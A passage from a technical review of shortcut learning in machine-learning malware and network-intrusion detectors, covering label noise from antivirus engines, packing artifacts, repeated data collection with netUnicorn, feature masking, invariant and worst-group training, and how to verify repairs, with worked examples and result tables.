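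Joyce and colleagues prefer a measure based on precision and recall, which fell from 0.997 to 0.572. But malware makes up about half of the main test set and only 2% of the challenge test, which alone would lower the measure. AUROC doesn't depend on the class ratio. A detector that had only copied the engines' first verdicts would have had an AUROC of about 0.5 on the challenge files, so this detector must have learned something more general.

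The challenge set contains only malware that the engines had missed. An auditor also needs files that the engines first flagged and later cleared, to test whether a detector has learned their false alarms. *Benchmarking Label Dynamics of VirusTotal Engines* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents a dataset of daily verdicts on more than 14,000 files over a year, from which an auditor could select files whose verdicts changed in either direction. Experts should still check a few of these files, because the later verdict can also be wrong.

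The last test is for packing. In a simple design from *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018), the auditor packs both the benign and the malicious test files with the same tool and scans them again. If the detector now flags both classes at similar rates, it is responding to the packer. The auditor should include at least one packer absent from training and confirm that the packed programs still work. Aghakhani and colleagues found that about 95% of their packed programs behaved as before. Commercial programs packed by their makers are also useful to test, since customers actually have these files.

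*Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023) reports that static detectors, which don't run the file, seem able to catch malware protected with off-the-shelf packers. A detector that flagged every packed program would also catch this malware, so interpreting the result also requires the false-positive rate on packed benign programs.

### The case for trusting the engines

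A vote among engines may be the best label available for millions of files, because experts can't analyse that many by hand and security companies have samples and customer reports that researchers lack. In simulations, *Statistical Estimation of Malware Detection Metrics in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2018) finds majority voting almost perfect with five detectors if their error rates are below 10%. But voting corrects a mistake only if most of the detectors don't make it. If five detectors each err 10% of the time independently, the majority is wrong in about 0.9% of cases, while five copies of one such detector are wrong in 10%.

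The evidence suggests that antivirus engines are mostly reliable on ordinary unpacked programs. They produced almost no false alarms on Zhu and colleagues' 156 unobfuscated programs, and few of the apps labeled malicious in LAMDA were later relabeled benign. The known errors are concentrated in packed and disputed files, so experts with limited time can catch many of them by reviewing those files.

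Packing may also be legitimate evidence. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) suggests that obfuscation could itself be an indicator of malware, and calls for further study. Packing is weaker evidence when more benign programs are packed. In one security company's data, Aghakhani and colleagues found packing in 75% of malicious files and up to 50% of benign ones. At those rates, learning that a file is packed raises a 10% chance of malware to about 14%. They also cite a 2014 study of three million web downloads, where 58% of malicious files and 54% of benign ones were packed. There, the chance would rise only to about 11%.

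Some individual packers are better evidence of malware, since that study found a few only in malicious programs. A security team could reasonably use this to decide which files to examine first. It doesn't justify the behaviour of the six commercial engines, which flagged at least two thirds of the harmless programs whichever packer the researchers had used.

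## Repairing the data, the features and the training

Developers who find a shortcut can change the data, the features or the way they train the detector. They should usually start with the data, because only new data can break the link between an artifact and the class. Deleting a feature removes one trace of the artifact but may leave others. Special training methods need data in which the artifact does not reliably predict the class, so developers may have to collect more data anyway.

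### Collecting both classes in the same way

Developers of a testbed can randomly assign which machines produce attacks and when. For example, a coin toss could decide, for each of six machines in each hour of a 48-hour run, whether the machine produces ordinary traffic or an attack. Addresses and times would then carry almost no information about the class. If the machines run different operating systems, TTL values and TCP options would also carry almost none.

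Attack tools are harder to randomise, since ordinary users don't run them. Developers can use several tools for each attack, and can sometimes use an attack tool harmlessly, for example by giving a password guesser one correct password. For files, they can run both classes through the same sandbox and extraction software, and match the sources and dates of the two classes.

Some combinations will still be missing, usually malicious samples without the artifact and benign samples with it. Beltiukov and colleagues outline a repair for the Heartbleed flows in CIC-IDS-2017, where large server replies and long-lasting connections distinguished the attack from benign traffic. They would add benign traffic with large replies, such as downloads and streaming, and change the attack tool so that it closes its connections. Streaming might also supply long-lasting benign connections. They report no detector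 scores for this repair.

Mixing real traffic into a simulation, as Mahoney and Chan did, makes the benign class more varied but does nothing for the attacks.

### netUnicorn and repeated collection

Developers seldom know in advance which variation their data lacks. Beltiukov and colleagues proposed finding out through a loop:

1. Collect benign and malicious traffic and train a detector.
2. Explain the detector, for instance with a Trustee tree.
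3. Ask an expert whether the leading rules make sense for the attack.
4. Trace any suspicious rule to its cause in the collection.
5. Remove that cause, collect new data and start again.

With their software, netUnicorn, the last step takes little work. An experimenter divides data collection into tasks, such as starting a web server, recording packets or running an attack tool, arranges them in sequences called pipelines, and assigns each pipeline to machines chosen by location or type. netUnicorn selects the version of each task that suits the machine, so moving an experiment to another network requires changing only two or three lines of code. A password-guessing experiment took about 80 lines of code, and two later rounds added 10 and 20 lines.

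That is the experiment described earlier, in which the detectors relied first on TTL and then on the server's initial window size. Beltiukov and colleagues also tried repairs that required less work. The table shows F1 scores on traffic from several cloud providers for detectors trained only on data from a campus network.

| Training data | Simple neural network | Boosted trees | Random forest | TabNet |
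|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| First dataset, TTL dropped | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Second dataset (more varied machines) | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Second dataset, doubled in size | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Second dataset, noise added to window size | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Second dataset, window size dropped | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
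| Third dataset (changed attack, more varied benign traffic) | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Dropping the window size brought the simple neural network and TabNet close to their final scores. It didn't help the boosted trees or the random forest, perhaps because they relied on other traces of the same machines. Oddly, both did better when the researchers added noise to the window size instead of dropping it, even though dropping a feature removes all of its information and noise only obscures it. Some of these differences may be chance. Only the third dataset worked well for all four models.

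The comparison is somewhat biased in favour of new data. The third dataset has about 150,000 flows and the second about 15,000, so doubling the second did little to control for size. The share of attacks also rose, from about 12% to 39%.

The choice of test traffic also affected the measured improvement. In another version of the experiment, the researchers changed both the cloud and the campus traffic in each round. The three models they report started at 0.66 to 0.71 instead of 0.56 to 0.61 and finished with the same scores as before. About 0.1 of the original improvement therefore seems to come from a closer match between the training and test activities, which still leaves a large gain of 0.21 to 0.28.

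Even the repaired detectors had partly learned to recognize one attack tool. When the researchers guessed passwords with a different program, Hydra, F1 was between 0.81 and 0.87. After they retrained the detectors on attacks from both tools in equal proportions, F1 rose to between 0.91 and 0.96.

The loop depends on an expert to recognise a bad rule, and it can only produce traffic that somebody can script. Beltiukov and colleagues say that realistic benign traffic for a large company would need a more complex set-up than theirs, and that devices with closed firmware are hard to include. They also used CICFlowMeter in every round, so collecting more data would not remove an artifact the tool created.

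### Later collection systems

netUnicorn chooses the machines but doesn't control conditions on the network between them. *Demystifying Network Foundation Models* (2025) describes NetReplica, an emulator that lets researchers set the properties of a congested link, such as its capacity. Varying those settings for both classes could stop a detector from using network speed as a shortcut.

Pramana combines NetReplica with NetGent, which operates real applications such as video calls. A researcher describes the data in ordinary language, a language model turns the description into a formal specification, and the researcher confirms it. To test the design, Daneshamooz, Vuong and colleagues (2026) gathered 255 data requests from 66 published papers. The current version of Pramana covers 27% of them, while no earlier tool covers more than 11%. Pramana controls only one congested link per experiment.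 The team trained no attack detectors, so the paper is evidence that varied data is getting easier to collect, but not that detectors trained on such data avoid shortcuts.

*ConCap* (2025) presents a system that generates and labels attack traffic in containers, which are isolated software environments. It reports that, for machine learning, the resulting flows are equivalent to those from benchmark datasets or a real smart home. Equivalence to a benchmark is only partly reassuring, because the benchmark's attacks may contain artifacts. Developers would also need to generate benign traffic in the same containers, because adding container-made attacks to traffic recorded in an office would create a new difference between attack and benign traffic.

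### Dropping, masking and rewriting fields

Developers who can't collect new data can change what the detector receives. In intrusion data, they can usually drop addresses, flow identifiers and absolute timestamps, because these differ on other networks. In raw packets or files, deleting a field moves everything after it, so developers often overwrite the field with a constant such as zero.

Developers who set a field to zero in the training data must also set it to zero when the detector is in use. A neural network trained on a field that is always zero hasn't learned how to handle other values, so they could change its output unpredictably. Filling the field with fresh random values during training should instead teach the network to ignore it. But random values add noise, and in the tests in *Bias in the Shadows* they lowered accuracy more on average than zeros did.

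Overwriting the padding in a Windows program hides the padding's contents but not its length, which may also indicate whether the program is malicious. Developers can delete the padding altogether, since the copy that the detector reads doesn't have to run.

Some fields contain both an artifact and a real signal, and rewriting can sometimes separate the two. For example, absolute TCP sequence numbers and timestamps help to identify a connection, but the changes in these values from one packet to the next reflect packet length and timing. *Bias in the Shadows* replaced timestamps with differences in six datasets, and neither of its two models lost more than three percentage points of accuracy. Doing the same with sequence numbers also lowered accuracy only slightly, except for NetMamba on the Surfshark VPN traffic described earlier. The paper trained and tested its models on the same datasets,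 so these figures measure the accuracy lost by rewriting, not whether rewriting helps on another network.

Developers can likewise replace the destination port with a count of the ports that each source has tried.

Shortcuts based on packed sections in Windows programs are harder to repair. Developers can rewrite a section name that identifies the packer, but the random-looking contents still reveal the packing, and the original code stays hidden. If they drop the section, they may also lose evidence about a packer that only malware uses. A better repair is to add packed benign programs to the training data while keeping the unpacked ones, as Aghakhani and colleagues did.

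*Bias in the Shadows* argues against removing suspect fields in every case. The server name may help identify an app but be poor evidence of malware, because attackers can change it. On a fixed industrial network, even addresses may be useful. Willinger and colleagues add that an expert may distrust a rule at first and later find it legitimate. Developers who do remove a field should check, as with ablation, whether the remaining features can predict it.

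### Looking for rules that hold across sources

Ordinary training, also called empirical risk minimisation, minimises the average loss over all samples, regardless of where or when they were collected. Other methods use each sample's source or collection period, which researchers call its environment, to favour rules that work in every environment.

Suppose a developer has two equal-sized collections, A and B, and half the files in each are malicious. A leftover string matches the label (present in malware, absent from benign files) for 90% of the files in A and 70% in B. A behavioural feature matches the label for 80% of the files in both. Across the two collections, each feature matches the label for 80% of the files, so ordinary training does not favour the behavioural feature.

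Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, splits a model into an encoder Φ, which summarises a file, and a classifier w, which labels the summary. *Invariance Principle Meets Vicinal Risk Minimization* (2024) restates the objective as follows:

minimise Σ_e ℓ_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, where w must also minimise ℓ_e(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄ in every environment e

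Here ℓ_e is the average loss in environment e, and the condition means that no other classifier would lower it in any environment. A summary containing only the string fails this condition, because a file with the string has a 90% chance of being malicious in A and a 70% chance in B. A summary containing only the behaviour passes, because a file with the behaviour has an 80% chance of being malicious in both.

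This problem is hard to solve directly. A common approximation, IRMv1, replaces the condition with a penalty:

minimise Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ × (dR_e(s × Φ)/ds at s = 1)²]

In this version Φ gives the detector's score directly, R_e is its average loss in environment e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The multiplier s makes the score more or less confident. If the derivative isn't zero, a different level of confidence would lower the loss in that environment. For the string, the best score for A and B together is plus or minus 1.39, the log-odds of 80%. With the usual logarithmic loss, the derivative is 1.39 × (0.8 − 0.9) = −0.14 in A and +0.14 in B, so each environment adds a penalty of about 0.019λ. For the behaviour, both derivatives are 0.

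The penalty works only if the artifact's link to the label differs between environments. If the string matched the label for 90% of the files in both environments, it would incur no penalty.

### Training on the worst group

Worst-group training, or group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the loss in whichever group currently has the highest:

minimise over θ the maximum over groups g of the average loss ℓ(θ; x, y) in g

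Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for a sample and y for its label. A group is typically a combination of class and artifact, such as malware without the string. The string detector in the first worked example had an average error rate of only 4.5%, but it misclassified every malicious file without the string and every benign file with it. A detector that used behaviour and misclassified about 10% of each group would have a higher average error but a much lower worst-group error (10% instead of 100%), so this method would select it.

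According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the method needs a group label for every training and validation sample. Somebody must therefore already know about the artifact. According to the same study, concentrating on the group with the highest loss can still produce a classifier about as biased as an ordinary one.

Large networks can also memorise every training sample, which brings the loss close to zero in all groups and leaves worst-group training little to improve. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites experiments by Sagawa and colleagues in which this method generalised well only with strong regularisation, which tightly limits how closely the model can fit the training data.

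### Hiding the source from the detector

Adversarial training adds a second network, the discriminator, which tries to guess a sample's source from the encoder's summary. The two sides have opposing objectives:

encoder and classifier: minimise L_class − λ × L_source

discriminator: minimise L_source

L_class is the loss on the malware labels, and L_source is the discriminator's loss on the source labels. The encoder does best when its summary can be used to predict whether a file is malicious but not which source it came from.

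*LFreeDA* (2025) uses a variant to adapt Windows malware detectors to newer files. The two sources are labeled older files and unlabeled newer ones, so nobody has to label the new files first. It also trains the encoder to help reconstruct the input, which makes it less likely to discard useful information.

The method fails when source and class coincide. If all the benign apps come from Google Play and all the malware comes from Chinese stores, an encoder that removes information about the store must also remove information about the class. The problem is milder when malware makes up half of the old files and a tenth of the new ones. The class then partly predicts the period, so training the encoder to hide the period also pushes it to remove information about the class.

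### Penalising forbidden features

Developers can also penalise a detector for responding to features that they have ruled out. This needs a list of forbidden features, F, but no source labels:

minimise Σ ℓ(θ; x, y) + λ × Σ_{i in F} (∂f(x)/∂x_i)²

The second sum is large when small changes to forbidden features change the detector's output f. The method needs a model with gradients, which rules out ordinary decision trees. If the forbidden feature is a single column, deleting it is simpler and more certain to work. The penalty is more useful for features like padding, whose position differs from file to file.

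A detector can keep this penalty low and still depend on the feature. Suppose its output is 1/(1 + e^(−10h)), where h is a forbidden header value. For a file with h = 1, the output is 0.99995 and its derivative is only about 0.0005, so the penalty is almost zero. Yet changing h to 0 would lower the output to 0.5. Penalising the derivative of the log-odds instead of the probability solves this problem, because that derivative is 10. It doesn't stop the detector from using a feature that carries the same information but isn't on the list.

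### A test on ten years of Android apps

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TIF*, tested invariant training on Android malware detectors. They trained on about 52,000 apps from 2014, treated each month as an environment, and tested on apps from 2015 to June 2025. The first stage of their method groups the apps in each class around several learned centres, so that very different malware families don't have to share one pattern. The second stage continues this grouping and adds a penalty like IRMv1's, with a separate multiplier for each month.

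The table gives F1 scores averaged over months. All rows except the last use DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses DREBIN's features. T-stability is a linear detector that restricts features whose usefulness changes over time.

| Training method | 2015 | 2018 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.859 | 0.726 | 0.689 | 0.638 |
| Grouping in the first stage only | 0.902 | 0.760 | 0.704 | 0.637 |
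| Grouping in both stages, no penalty | 0.913 | 0.750 | 0.720 | 0.658 |
| Grouping in the first stage, penalty in the second | 0.900 | 0.771 | 0.731 | 0.662 |
| Full method | 0.928 | 0.794 | 0.717 | 0.665 |
| T-stability | 0.824 | 0.718 | 0.716 | 0.662 |

The full method beats ordinary training in every year. In 2015, most of the gain comes from grouping in both stages, which adds 0.054, while the invariance penalty adds another 0.015. The penalty adds 0.044 in 2018, but in 2021 the full method does slightly worse than the version without the penalty. T-stability, which is much simpler, scores almost the same that year.

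Two other detectors, MalScan and BERTroid, also improved by about 0.06 in 2015. Standard ways of preventing overfitting helped DeepDrebin less, and the best of them reached 0.869 that year. Zheng and colleagues don't compare their method with plain IRMv1, worst-group training or adversarial training, so the experiment can't show which of the four methods works best.

The benefit was smaller for new malware families. In the first test period, F1 rose from 0.911 to 0.949 for families that were in the training data and from 0.903 to 0.918 for families that weren't. The best length for an environment also depended on how long after training the detector was tested. Monthly environments gave 0.928 in 2015, compared with 0.915 for quarterly ones, but in 2020 monthly environments gave 0.732 and quarterly ones 0.764. Developers would have to choose a length before knowing how long they will use the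 detector.

The yearly decline is harder to interpret. The paper gives the share of malware as about 10% per year, but its counts work out to about 30% in 2015 and 12% in 2016. This fall in the share of malware may explain some of the decline after 2015, but it doesn't affect comparisons within one year.

The experiment also shows why the choice of environments matters. After invariant training, the ten most important features for Airpush, an advertising malware family, included Google Play's web address and, in the later samples, Google's advert component. Earlier experiments had linked these features to an app's store and age. They may reflect real behaviour here, since Airpush displays adverts. But if benign and malicious apps come from different stores in every month, comparing months can't reveal that the store is an artifact.

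### When ordinary training does as well

Before using one of these methods, developers should try ordinary training on data from several sources. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Domain Shift in Permission-Based Android Malware Detection* (2026) does this with two datasets and five ensemble classifiers.

| Training data | Accuracy on PerMalDroid | Accuracy on NATICUSdroid |
|---|---|---|
| PerMalDroid only | 89–90% | 85–87% |
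| NATICUSdroid only | 69–73% | About 97% |
| Both | 85–88% | About 97% |

Adding labelled data from the second source removed most of the performance loss without a special training method, but it did not work better than training on the test source alone. The detectors trained on apps from both datasets may have learned the shortcuts of both, and only testing on a third dataset could show whether they did.

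An experiment outside malware detection raises doubts about adversarial training. *PINsight* (2026) examines an attack that infers a person's PIN from disturbances in Wi-Fi signals. The attack's developers had credited adversarial training for its success in new settings, but *PINsight* found that the model did equally well without it. The paper suggests that the variety in the training data had already taught the model to generalise. The task is quite different from malware detection, but the same comparison would be easy to run on a malware detector.

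*Generative Classifier for Domain Generalization* (2025) proves that limiting a model to invariant features raises the lowest loss it can achieve on its training sources. The increase is at least as large as a measure of the label information that those features leave out. Some of that information may come from artifacts, but some may be real evidence available in only one source.

### Verifying the repair

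Developers should first repeat the check that found the shortcut. If a surrogate tree split first on TTL, they should build a new tree for the repaired detector. If swapping app stores made the detector fail, they should swap them again. Passing the check shows only that the detector no longer relies on that particular shortcut. In the netUnicorn experiment, the detector switched from relying on TTL to relying on window size.

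The next check should therefore use a different method from the one that exposed the problem. If that method was attribution, developers can edit individual samples or test on independent data. Beltiukov and colleagues ran LIME and SHAP on their final models and found no obvious shortcut, but these methods use the same features as the tree, so the scores on cloud traffic are better evidence.

However, the researchers had also used those scores to guide the repair, citing poor results on the cloud traffic as one reason for calling the window size a shortcut. By the last round, that traffic was no longer a fully independent test. They also tested three of the models with the server in a cloud and the clients on campus. F1 rose from 0.32–0.59 to 0.93–0.94, but the clients were still on the campus that supplied the training data. A better final test would use a network not used in the earlier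 rounds.

Developers also need a control for the repair. If they collected more data, they should train another detector on an equally large dataset collected in the old way. If they changed the training method, they should compare it with ordinary training on the same samples, using the same limits on overfitting.

A successful repair may lower the score on the original test set, where the shortcut still works. In the netUnicorn experiment, all four models began with an F1 of 1.0 on campus traffic and ended between 0.88 and 0.97, while their scores on cloud traffic rose by about 0.3 or more. But a repair that removes real evidence will also lower the original score, so developers should compare recall for each attack or malware family before and after the repair. If recall for one attack falls on the original data and doesn't rise on independent data, the repair has probably removed real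 evidence.
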